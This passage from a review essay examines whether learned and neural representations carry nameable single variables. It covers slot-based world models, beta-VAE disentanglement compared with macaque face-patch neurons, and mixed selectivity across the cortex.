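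where $H$ is the number of steps ahead. The order of slots is arbitrary, so the program first pairs each predicted slot with a goal slot in the way that gives the smallest total distance. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again. A separate network, trained to imitate a few expert demonstrations, supplies the initial guess for the actions.

The four simulated tasks are pressing a button, pulling a lever, stacking blocks and fitting a square nut over a peg. The table shows success rates over 50 attempts:

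| Version | Button | Lever | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Without slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Slots, imitation without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Slots, planning without imitation | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Slots made little difference on the two easier tasks and a large difference on the two harder ones, though the rates of 22% and 4% come from only eleven and two successes. The third row shows that imitation alone achieved most of the success, with planning adding three successes in stacking and two with the nut. The imitating network also takes slots as input, so the slots may have helped imitation more than prediction.

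DINO-WM failed every attempt in Spieler and colleagues' tests, despite scoring 91% on Push-T. Their tests ran whole tasks from start to finish, rather than the short segments DINO-WM is usually tested on, and gave the models no readings of the robot's position.

### More objects than in training

In principle, a shared $f$ can process any number of slots, so a model trained on three balls could run on six. These evaluations don't show whether its predictions would still be good. Nam and colleagues fix the number of slots for each task, and Nazirjonov and colleagues leave tests with more objects to future work.

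The closest evidence comes from other kinds of models. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) trained an object-centric agent to work out the rules of a board game with 9 objects and tested it with 16. The agent made more errors on most rules but still used some of what it had learned. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) combined learned objects with human-written logical rules. This system did better than ordinary networks on pictures with more digits than the training pictures had.

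The computation needed also grows quickly with the number of objects. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that modelling every pair of objects takes work proportional to the square of their number, so ten times as many objects means about a hundred times as many pairs.

### Changing one number and watching the prediction

A person can usually tell which object a slot represents by looking at its mask, but the 128 numbers inside the slot are harder to interpret. Nothing in Slot-MPC's objective makes one number represent size and another position. The planning cost doesn't either, because it stays the same when all the slots are rotated in the same way, as with LeJEPA.

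In a world model, the usual test of changing one variable and decoding the result can also cover the prediction:

1. Encode a scene and change one number in one slot, by an amount that is common in the data.
2. Decode the result. Only that object should change, and only in one property that has a name.
3. Run the predictor from the original slots and from the edited ones. The two futures should differ as the named change would make them differ. If the edit moved a ball aside, for example, a collision might no longer happen.
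4. Repeat this in other scenes and with other slots. The number should have the same meaning each time.

If the test succeeds, the shared format saves work because each name applies to every slot. A person would need 128 names for Slot-MPC's four slots instead of 512.

The third step can reveal mixtures of variables that a single frame doesn't show. Suppose a slot stores a ball's position $p$ and its speed per frame $v$ as $a = (p+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (p-v)/\sqrt{2}$. Raising $a$ by 1 moves the ball 0.71 units to the right and adds 0.71 to its speed. The decoded frame shows only the move, so a person would probably label $a$ "position". But five frames later, the ball is 4.24 units further along than it would have been, rather than the 0.71 expected from a change in position alone. The third step also detects when a model stores position twice and uses one copy for drawing and the other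 for predicting.

For C-JEPA, the second step would first require training a decoder. Researchers have mostly had other aims. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) notes that work on object dynamics usually tries to improve prediction, planning or generalization, and less often examines how a model organizes physical information internally. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) says the robot model FOCUS uses objects for control, not interpretability.

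### Variables that the designer names

A designer can also give some variables a meaning before training starts. *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) represents a scene with many "particles" instead of a few slots. Each particle has two numbers for position, two for size, one for depth, one for transparency, and a list of unnamed numbers for appearance. The decoder draws a small picture from the appearance numbers, scales it and pastes it at the given position. Depth determines which particle covers which.

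The first six numbers therefore pass the decoding step almost by construction, because changing the position moves the pasted picture. Nobody labelled any positions, but the designers made position a variable and wrote its meaning into the decoder. Nothing in the design guarantees the same for the appearance numbers, which may still mix colour with shape.

This structure can also improve prediction. Daniel and colleagues compared the model with one of the same design and size that used a fixed grid of patches. On Bridge, a set of real robot videos with written instructions, the distance between generated and real videos fell from 146.9 to 47.8. On BAIR, another set of robot videos, the distances were almost the same (164.4 and 163.9). The method needs a nearly still camera and scenes that resemble one another.

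Each particle also stays near the patch of the picture where it started. An object that crosses the whole picture therefore passes from one particle to another, so a person can read "position" at any moment but can't follow the object by watching one particle.

A named variable can also change when the property it stands for does not. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, built a world model on an earlier version of these particles and recorded an object's variables around 39 moments when a robot arm touched it. The position, size and appearance variables began to shift in the ten frames before contact, when the arm was close. Anyone relying on the label "position" would have wrongly concluded that the object had moved. The robot learned to reach for the object but struggled to grasp and lift it, and did worse than DreamerV3, a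 world model without objects. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that the shifting variables caused the poor control, but they tested only two training runs and did not check whether removing the shift improved it.

*ORD-WM* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes more of the variables' meaning in advance. A segmentation model cuts out the objects, and an encoder describes the shape of each with a set of three-dimensional vectors. The predictor outputs only a rotation and a shift for each object, which the program applies exactly, so the object's shape cannot drift. A person can read the predicted motion in degrees and millimetres. Over whole trajectories of about 170 steps, the error in the predicted surfaces was 4.7 millimetres, compared with 131.6 when the predictor could change the vectors freely. But the model discovered neither the objects nor the variables for their motion, since training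 used the true motion of each object.

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, build in a weaker assumption by dividing each slot into a part that should stay constant over time and a part that may change. In a world of simple moving shapes, linear predictors could read colour and shape from the constant part, and position and speed from the changing part. Grouping features into slots without this division had made position and speed easier to read than in the original DINOv2 features, but colour and shape harder. Even with the division, the variables within each part can still be mixed. A traffic light's colour would also go in the changing part, as a car's position would.

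### Names from labelled pictures

Naming a variable requires a link to human words, usually supplied by labels. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) measures how many labels are needed. Its model works on still pictures, without prediction. It combines Slot Attention with a VAE and divides each slot into blocks for position, shape, colour, size, material and whether the slot contains an object. The model learns from most pictures only by reconstructing them. For the labelled ones, training pairs slots with true objects and penalizes wrong values in each block.

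The table shows how often the named variables were correct on CLEVR, a set of 70,000 rendered scenes. The last row is the accuracy of a random guess, given CLEVR's three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials:

| Labelled pictures | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (1%) | 71% | 22% | 88% | 84% |
| 3,500 (5%) | 81% | 44% | 96% | 90% |
| 10,500 (15%) | 84% | 79% | 97% | 94% |
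| 70,000 (100%) | 93% | 91% | 99% | 97% |
| Random guess | 33% | 13% | 50% | 50% |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that structural properties such as size need few labels and surface properties such as colour need many. But material is also a surface property, and the model learned it early. The number of possible values may matter as much, since there are eight colours and only two materials.

Labeling seven hundred pictures is also more work than it sounds, because someone has to label every object in each picture, up to ten of them. If the model's errors were independent, it got all four properties of an object right about 11% of the time with 1% of the labels, 61% with 15%, and 81% with all of them. With 1% of the labels, it was also right only 66% of the time about whether a slot contained an object.

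These errors affected reasoning that used the named variables. A program that searches for logical rules could learn "contains a yellow sphere" with 1% of the labels, but it needed labels on 75% of the pictures to learn "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube".

In this method, the labels shape the variables during training rather than name variables the model had already formed. Someone also has to choose the properties in advance. The labels push the colour block to contain colour, but they don't remove colour from the other blocks, so a person would still have to change the colour block and decode the result to check that it alone controls the colour.

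### Water, relations and intentions

Slots compete for regions of a picture, which suits cups and balls better than water. When someone pours water from a jug into two glasses, one body of water becomes two, so no fixed number of slots is right throughout. According to *World Models*, the whole approach is limited by its assumption that the world divides cleanly into separate things. *SCOUT* (2026), a robot planner that gives each object an explicit position in space, covers only rigid objects and actions that neither add nor remove objects. The rigid motions in ORD-WM keep a bowl's shape intact, so they cannot represent water, which changes shape. A model could follow water with many small particles, but then no single variable would hold the water level, and a person would have to compute it from all the particles.

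Some properties belong to a whole scene and not to any object in it. Tiwari and colleagues also tried to predict from close-up photographs where on the body a skin lesion was. With labels for 75% of the pictures, the rule "melanoma on the back" scored about 0.9 out of 1 on predictions from a model with one vector for the whole picture. The rule scored at most 0.1 on predictions from their model with two slots, one for the lesion and one for the background. They attribute the low score to the slots, since the signs of body location are spread across the picture.

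A model can store relations between slots. The model by Feng and colleagues uses a graph to record which objects are interacting at each moment, and its plans are sequences of these graphs. To move a kettle to the stove, the robot must first make its arm interact with the kettle, then make the kettle interact with the stove. A person can read these steps, so this is a simple example of a readable abstract plan. Removing the graph reduced success on one set of robot tasks from 81% to 63%. However, the graph links two objects only while one affects the other's motion. It would not link two friends in different cities, although their friendship could explain much of what each does next.

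Daniel and colleagues' model has a variable that is slightly closer to an intention. Each particle has a "latent action", seven unnamed numbers that describe the part of its next change that the past doesn't determine. In Super Mario Bros. videos, for example, the same frame can lead to different moves, and the model can sample several. The latent action covers only the next step, so it doesn't represent a goal that lasts while the character goes around an obstacle.

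Even if a model had a variable for a lasting goal, changing it would affect only the predicted future, not the current picture. Different goals can lead to the same future, since a person who walks to the fridge may be hungry or may be fetching milk for a guest. A reader would therefore have to compare the variable's effects across many situations to name it. Naming variables for the salesperson's unspoken rules of thumb that Byrnes describes would be even harder.

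## Face neurons in the macaque compared with a beta-VAE

Animals learn to see largely without labels, so their brains might also contain variables that each follow one nameable property. Higgins, Chang and colleagues compared neurons in macaque monkeys with the latent variables of beta-VAEs in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021). They found that single neurons often matched single latent variables, and proposed that the visual system may also learn by disentangling.

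### Face patches and the axis code

The inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, contains face patches, which are clusters of neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* describes how the neurons' responses change from the back patches to the front. Neurons in the rearmost patch respond to parts of faces, and those in the middle patches respond to whole faces seen from a particular angle. Neurons in the anterior medial patch (AM) respond to a face's identity from any angle.

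Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, worked out a simple rule for these responses. They described each face by 50 numbers and drew 2,000 random faces from the resulting "face space", according to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*. Half of the numbers describe shape, based on the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. The other half describe appearance, meaning what remains after a program has warped every face so that its landmarks sit in the average position. If $f$ is the list of 50 numbers, a neuron's firing rate is roughly

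$$r = c \cdot f + c_0.$$

The list of weights $c$ is the neuron's preferred axis, and only a face's position along this axis affects the neuron. Suppose a neuron has weight 3 for eye distance, 4 for skin brightness and 0 for everything else. A face with the values (4, 0) and a face with the values (0, 3) both add 12 to its firing rate, although they look different. Chang and Tsao confirmed this kind of prediction by constructing very different faces that produced the same response in a neuron.

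In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) disputed the claim that it had "cracked the code" of face recognition. They argued that researchers had long proposed that many neurons together represent each person, so the rival idea of one neuron per person was a straw man.

An axis code is also a weaker property than disentanglement. The neuron in the example mixes eye distance with skin brightness, and rotating all the axes in the population gives new axes that still fit the formula. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, She, Benna and colleagues (2024) equate the axis code with linear mixed selectivity, in which a response is a weighted sum of several variables. In earlier work with a hand-built face model, explaining one AM neuron took about six of the model's variables on average. Higgins and colleagues asked whether a beta-VAE would find variables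 closer to the neurons' axes.

### The alignment score

The recordings, from *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2021), cover 159 AM neurons in two macaques. The macaques looked at 2,100 photographs of faces, each shown three to five times for 150 milliseconds at a time. Higgins and colleagues trained 400 beta-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, using ten random seeds for each of 40 values of $\beta$. They kept the 51 models that scored best on Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which measures agreement between runs.

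For each model, they predicted every neuron's firing rate from the latent variables with lasso regression, a method that sets weights to zero where it can do so without losing much accuracy. Let $R_{dj}$ be the size of the weight of variable $d$ for neuron $j$, and $p_{dj}$ that weight as a share of the neuron's total. With $D$ latent variables, the alignment score is

$$C = \sum_j \rho_j \Big(1 + \sum_d p_{dj} \log_D p_{dj}\Big),$$

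where $\rho_j$ is neuron $j$'s share of all the weight in the table. The expression in brackets is 1 if a neuron depends on one variable and 0 if it depends equally on all of them. Here is an invented case with four variables:

| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 | Bracket | Share $\rho_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Neuron B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
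| Neuron C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Neuron D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The alignment is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55. Neuron D, which the model cannot predict at all, has no effect on the score. The score also does not fall if many neurons depend on the same variable, so a model could reach 1 with a single useful variable. Higgins and colleagues checked for this separately and found that different neurons tended to match different variables of the beta-VAE.

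### What the comparison found

The beta-VAEs aligned better with the neurons than any of the other models, which included principal and independent component analysis, an autoencoder without noise, an ordinary VAE, two face-recognition networks and the hand-built face model. To see how high a score to expect, Higgins and colleagues also treated random subsets of 10 to 50 neurons as models of the full 159. The subsets scored below 1 because other neurons in the population respond in similar ways. The beta-VAEs' scores did not differ reliably from those of the subsets (p = 0.43).

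They then replaced the neurons with artificial ones, each a random weighted sum of the real responses. Alignment fell sharply for both the beta-VAEs and the neuron subsets. This is the best evidence in the study that the neurons' own axes are special, because mixing should not have reduced alignment if those axes were arbitrary. But the mixing was drastic because all the weights were positive. Even if the real neurons had been independent, any two artificial ones would have had a correlation of about 0.64. The test therefore provides little evidence about milder mixtures of two or three neurons.

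Across all 400 models, alignment had a correlation of 0.96 with UDR, so the models that separated factors better also matched the neurons better. Some of this correlation may come from how the two scores are calculated. A higher $\beta$ leaves fewer latent variables carrying information, and UDR tends to be higher for models with few informative variables. Alignment can be higher for them too. If only 10 of a model's 50 variables carry information, a neuron that depends equally on all ten still gets 0.41 in the bracket, because $D$ is 50. This can't be the whole explanation, since the relationship also held among models with the same $\beta$, and a random baseline as sparse as the beta-VAEs aligned less well.

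A high alignment score does not mean that single variables explain most of what the neurons do. Higgins and colleagues found that, for only about 10% of the neurons, the best single variable of a beta-VAE explained more than half as much variance as all 50 variables of the hand-built model together. The beta-VAEs also captured less information overall than most of the other models.

Using the beta-VAE, Higgins and colleagues reconstructed recognizable faces from the activity of only 12 neurons. For 62 faces left out of training, they paired each latent variable with one neuron, estimated the variable from that neuron's activity and passed the estimates to the model's decoder. The ordinary VAE needed 27 neurons to produce recognizable faces, and the autoencoder needed 30. When 300 people ranked the pictures, they preferred the beta-VAE's to the autoencoder's but showed no significant preference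 between the beta-VAE's and the ordinary VAE's.

### How well people could name the variables

Another 300 people tried to name the 11 latent variables the beta-VAE had found. For each variable, they saw two faces change as the variable moved through its range, and chose from 17 options, such as "age", "smiling" and "none of the above". On average, 32.1% agreed on a label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement exceeded 30% for six of the 11 variables, and ranged from 70.5% for the clearest to 10.9% for the least clear, which is no better than chance.

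Some of the disagreement was only about wording, as when people split between "hair density" and "hair length". Other splits, such as "gender" against "hair length" or "age" against "hair density", suggest that one variable changed two properties at once. Choosing from a list was also easier than naming a variable from scratch, because Higgins and colleagues had compiled the list from words that six pilot participants chose for the same kind of face changes.

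The neurons' labels come from the latent variables they were matched to. Higgins and colleagues describe one neuron as sensitive to gender because its firing follows a variable that appears to change a face's gender. That description could be wrong if the variable is misnamed or if the neuron doesn't match it well.

### Whether the visual system learns by disentangling

Higgins and colleagues argue that disentangling is a plausible learning objective for the visual brain, because it needs no teacher and produced the best match to the neurons. Their ordinary VAE is the most informative comparison, since it differed only in $\beta$ and shared the same architecture and training pictures. However, the match is indirect evidence about the brain's objective, because different objectives can produce similar variables.

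Chang and colleagues found that CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects other than faces, explained the neurons' responses as well as the hand-built face model did on some sets of faces. They measured how much of the responses a model can explain, whereas Higgins and colleagues tested whether single variables match single neurons. Their result still shows that a network can acquire much of the relevant information without a disentangling objective.

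Training on mirrored versions of the monkeys' test faces gave the beta-VAEs an advantage over one of the face-recognition networks, which had learned from 982,803 unrelated photographs, but not over the ordinary VAE or the autoencoder, which had the same training as the beta-VAEs. The broad pattern also held for the 62 new faces. A larger gap remains between the models' experience and a monkey's, because the test photographs were frontal, centred and grey, with normal lighting and no beards or strong expressions, while a monkey sees faces at all angles and distances. The beta-VAE also depends on large, well-aligned collections to separate factors cleanly, and it found at least twice as many variables when trained on a more suitable set of faces.

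The study also covers only one patch. Two later studies looked at the human brain, but neither tests the match between single neurons and single factors:

- *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) reports axis coding of objects in about 41% of visually responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right. One channel's axis ran from natural to artificial objects. Each axis was a weighted sum of a neural network's features, so it could still combine several factors.
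- *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (2024) used brain scans. A disentangled VAE predicted activity in two face areas about as well as a standard VAE and a face-recognition network did. The predictions were weighted sums of all the latent variables, which can largely undo a rotation, so this result neither supports nor contradicts a match with single variables.

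### Mixtures that fit better than single neurons

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues reanalysed the same 159 neurons and 400 beta-VAEs and reached a different conclusion. They clustered the population's responses and treated each cluster as a direction that combines several neurons. These directions tended to match the beta-VAEs' variables better than single neurons did.

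The directions were also easier to interpret than single neurons, according to an automated test. A program takes the nine faces that most excite a neuron or direction, then guesses which of two other faces also excites it by choosing the one that looks more like the nine. It guessed better for directions than for neurons at every level of difficulty.

This weakens the claim that the single neuron is the natural unit to read, though some of the improvement may have other causes. Combining neurons averages out noise, which matters when each face appears only a few times. Clustering also made directions easier to interpret in untrained image networks, so a better score doesn't necessarily reflect anything the system has learned. The scores also came from a program instead of human judges.

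*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) supports narrow tuning but suggests that the neurons are tuned to different variables. Its experiments swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between photographs of macaques. Neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch mostly responded to local features, with very little selectivity for combinations. A neuron tuned to the eyes is readable, but it does not encode age or gender, because those alter many parts of a face together.

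### Why a code might separate shape from texture

A brain could separate some properties because doing so saves information. In *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation*, Ibáñez-Berganza, Lucibello and colleagues (2024) tested this idea for shape and texture. They compared two ways of compressing 400 photographs of 200 people, each photographed once with a neutral expression and once smiling. "Eigenface" coding finds the principal components of the original pixels. "Decoupled" coding first warps each face to the average shape, then stores the principal components of the warped pixels and of the landmark positions separately.

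The measure is description length $L$, the number of bits needed to store both the data and the model that compresses them. Decoupled coding is more efficient if

$$G = (L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{warped}}) - L_{\text{landmarks}}$$

is positive. When the pictures were 25 pixels wide, warping saved nothing. At 150 pixels, it saved about as much as the landmarks cost, and at 250 pixels it saved more than 10,000 bits per picture, far more than their cost. The warped pictures varied almost as much as the originals, but their pixels were more strongly correlated and so easier to compress. The saving was larger when the collection contained two expressions of the same person, because a smile moves the landmarks and leaves the texture mostly unchanged.

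This gives a reason why a code like the one Chang and Tsao described would be useful, but Ibáñez-Berganza and colleagues analysed only pictures, not neurons. They compared decoupled coding with one alternative and did not account for the processing needed to find the landmarks and warp the face. This kind of efficiency is also a reason only for dividing the variables into two groups, and the calculation does not require the variables within each group to have names.

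### Axes that change while the monkey looks

Even a neuron that encodes a single axis may not keep the same axis throughout its response. Liang She and colleagues compared AM neurons' responses to familiar and unfamiliar monkey faces. The neurons' axes were similar for both at first, but diverged from about 105 milliseconds after a face appeared. A decoder trained on late responses to unfamiliar faces recovered the features of familiar faces poorly.

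In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a more general change in AM and in a middle face patch, ML. Early in the response, a neuron's axes for faces and for other objects were similar. These axes pointed towards faces, which helps to detect faces. At around 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed in less than 20 milliseconds, while the axis for objects stayed the same. Along the two main dimensions of the object space, the face axis reversed in 62% of ML neurons and 57% of AM neurons. The neurons also began to respond to finer differences, which made individual faces easier to tell apart. Decoders trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa.

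Higgins and colleagues counted all the spikes between 50 and 350 milliseconds, so their data blend the early and late codes. A neuron that matches one latent variable on average could follow different properties at different moments. The new axes that Shi and colleagues found could also be hard to name. Along one neuron's new axis, the eyes moved apart, the chin became rounder, the face looked more feminine and the complexion darkened. A person interpreting that neuron's firing would need to know what the monkey was looking at and how long ago the picture had appeared.

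## Neurons that respond to mixtures of variables

Outside the face patches, many cortical neurons respond to several unrelated variables, such as what an animal sees, how it moves and whether it expects a reward. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) contrast this with the traditional view that each neuron has its own function, like a gear in a clock. If most of the cortex mixes variables, the face neurons that often match single latent variables of a beta-VAE may be a special case. People might then be unable to read a brain-like network one unit at a time, even if it contains all the variables they want to know about.

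### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Suppose an animal sees a shape that is either red or blue and either a square or a circle. Let $C$ be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let $S$ be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. The average firing rate of any neuron over these four pictures fits the formula

$$r = b + w_C\,C + w_S\,S + w_{CS}\,C S.$$

A neuron has pure selectivity if its rate depends on colour alone or shape alone. It has linear mixed selectivity if both $w_C$ and $w_S$ differ from zero but $w_{CS}$ is zero, so that the two effects simply add up. If $w_{CS}$ is not zero, the effect of colour depends on the shape, and the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Here are three invented neurons, with rates in spikes per second:

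| Picture | Pure | Linear mixed | Nonlinear mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blue square | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Red circle | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Red square | 15 | 20 | 15 |

Changing blue to red adds 10 spikes to the linear mixed neuron's rate for both shapes. It adds 10 spikes to the nonlinear neuron's rate only if the shape is a square, so this neuron responds to the combination of red and square.

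Conjunctions matter when an animal has to learn a rule such as "respond to red circles and blue squares, but not to the other two pictures". This is the exclusive-or problem, because the animal should respond if the picture is red or square but not both. Suppose a downstream neuron receives $C$ and $S$ from two pure neurons and fires if $w_1 C + w_2 S$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It has to fire for a red circle, so $w_1 > \theta$, and for a blue square, so $w_2 > \theta$. It must stay silent for a blue circle, where the sum is 0, so $\theta$ can't be negative. But then $w_1 + w_2$ also exceeds $\theta$, so the neuron fires for a red square too, whatever its weights. Linear mixed neurons don't help, since their rates are also weighted sums of $C$ and $S$.

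One conjunction neuron with output $CS$ solves the problem. The sum $C + S - 2CS$ is 1 for the red circle and the blue square and 0 for the other two pictures, so a threshold of 0.5 works. The two pure neurons place the four pictures at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The conjunction neuron lifts one corner out of the plane. There are 16 ways to sort four pictures into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear readout can learn 14 of them from the pure neurons alone, and all 16 if it also receives the conjunction.

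### What happens when animals make mistakes

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues tested whether real neurons provide this flexibility. They analysed the activity of 237 neurons in monkeys performing a memory task. The neurons were in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions. A monkey saw two pictures one after the other. After a delay, it had to either recognize the sequence or look at the same pictures in the right order. Twelve possible sequences and two versions of the task made 24 conditions.

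One can divide 24 conditions into two groups in $2^{24}$ ways, or nearly 17 million. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the neurons' activity from how many of these divisions a linear readout could learn, and found it close to the maximum. Dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, although the activity still carried information about which pictures they had seen. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses. This suggests that the monkeys needed the mixtures to do the task, but the evidence is correlational. A lapse of attention could cause both the mistake and the drop in dimensionality.

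Later studies differ on whether these mixed responses weaken when an animal makes a mistake. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice in a navigation task where the rewarded direction depended on two cues by an exclusive-or rule. In the retrosplenial cortex, each cell carried 86% less information about the correct combination on error trials. The mice took about as long on these trials as on correct ones, so they had probably not lost interest. By contrast, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found no drop on error trials. In prefrontal cortex, the F-score for the interaction between variables averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. But noise alone gives an F-score of about 1, so the average neuron in this comparison showed little interaction that could have weakened.

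Nonlinear mixtures may need little learning. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in earlier models, they can arise when cells receive fixed random connections from neurons that encode the separate variables. However, random connections only partly reproduced the selectivity in the monkey recordings, and adding a rule that strengthens or weakens connections with experience brought the model closer. A network might therefore mix variables by default and adjust the mixtures through learning.

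### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of this question. It covers 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of laboratories. The version *Nature* published in July 2026 covers more than 14,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026).

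All the mice performed the same task. A striped image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The image appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others. Posani and colleagues modelled each neuron's firing with eight variables: the block, the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This gave each neuron a list of eight numbers, its selectivity profile.

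They then looked for groups of neurons with similar profiles within each region. A clustering algorithm will divide any data into groups, and correlations in the data can make those groups look real, so they compared the result with random profiles drawn from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and correlations. Neurons were significantly more clustered than these random profiles in only three regions: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and the upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Clustering became weaker from the sensory to the cognitive end of the cortex, with a rank correlation of −0.63.

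The test covered fewer than 43 regions because it required at least 50 neurons per region whose activity the model could predict. Of the visual and auditory areas, only the two primary ones qualified. A region with few neurons could also contain groups too faint to detect. But the method did find groups when Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several regions, and it found clear groups across the whole cortex. Neurons in different regions therefore differ in what they respond to, even if neurons within a region don't fall into distinct types.

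Neurons in a specialized group can still respond to a mixture of variables. In the primary visual area, some groups mainly followed whisker movements or the block, but another followed a combination of side, contrast and choice. Giving such a group one label would save work, but the label would stand for a mixture.

Posani and colleagues also measured the dimensionality of each region's activity over 16 conditions, made from four variables with two values each. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th principal component, the measure is

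$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Two equal variances give a value of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Dimensionality rose towards the cognitive regions and was lower where neurons were more grouped. In the extreme case, if all neurons belong to five groups and the members of each group respond identically, the population's activity can't have more than five dimensions.

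Yet in every region, a linear readout could make more than 90% of the possible divisions of the conditions. This can hold even though the regions differ in dimensionality, because a readout can use a direction with little variance if the noise along it is small. Even the specialized regions therefore mix variables enough to support flexible readout.

### The dispute over orbitofrontal cortex

Evidence from monkeys is less one-sided. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 1,008 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, made while two monkeys chose between two juices offered in different amounts. The researchers first grouped the responses without naming any variables, then searched ten candidate variables for the set that best reproduced the groups.

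Onken and colleagues found clear groups of neurons. When they allowed four variables, the best set was the value of each of the two juices on offer, the value of the chosen juice and which juice the monkey chose, the same four as in earlier work. The number four is less certain, because their matching score was highest with just two variables, the value of juice A when chosen and the value of juice B when chosen. They suggest that this happened because the score favours small sets and the variables were correlated in the task.

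Blanchard and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion for the same area. Their monkeys chose between gambles that differed in the stakes and in whether the animal would learn the outcome early. Neurons showed all kinds of combinations of sensitivity to these two variables and did not form a separate group for each. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the neurosurgery researcher Benjamin Hayden likewise says that risky choices engage a diverse population of neurons, not a cluster of value neurons.

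Onken and colleagues reply that Blanchard's team may have tested the wrong variables. Suppose a neuron encodes the value of the informative gamble and does not respond to the other gamble. If $v$ is the stake and $i$ is 1 for an informative gamble and 0 otherwise, its response is $v \times i$. The neuron has pure selectivity if the variable is "value of the informative gamble", but nonlinear mixed selectivity if the variables are stake and information. Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on the list of variables, just as a disentanglement score depends on the list of factors. The reply shows that Blanchard's data could be compatible with groups, but not that the groups exist.

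Some neurons in prefrontal cortex respond to a variable that is easy to name. In 2002, Nieder, Freedman and Miller found cells in monkeys that respond most strongly to a certain number of dots, largely regardless of how the dots look. Other prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of number and other aspects of the task. Because a region can contain both kinds, we can learn little about any particular cell from an average over the region.

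### The same information in two formats

Two brain areas can contain the same variables but arrange them differently. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots moved. The reward depended on both the accuracy of the judgment and the direction chosen. The monkeys' choices reflected both the dots and the likely reward.

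Ruff and colleagues recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which is important for seeing motion, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to make decisions. Both areas contained information about motion and reward. To compare how the areas represented these variables, they treated each neuron's firing rate as one coordinate in a space and found the direction in which activity changed most with motion and the direction in which it changed most with reward. Over 15 sessions, the angle between these directions was larger in MT than in the prefrontal area. A readout could recover the motion from MT activity without knowing the reward condition, while the same prefrontal activity could mean different motions under different reward conditions.

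You can't tell from single neurons whether a population represents two variables along separate or overlapping directions. In a simulation, Ruff and colleagues gave neurons fixed preferences for motion and let reward change their firing by random amounts. One random draw produced separate directions for motion and reward, while another from the same distribution produced overlapping ones. The difference depends on how the effects of reward are coordinated across the population.

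They also stimulated the two areas electrically. When the dots moved 100 degrees away from the stimulated neurons' preferred direction, stimulating MT shifted the monkeys' choices to a direction between the two. When the prefrontal area was stimulated, the monkeys chose either the dots' direction or the neurons' preferred one, and almost never a direction in between. The effect of prefrontal stimulation also depended strongly on which directions earned larger rewards. An artificial network with one module in each format had predicted both patterns.

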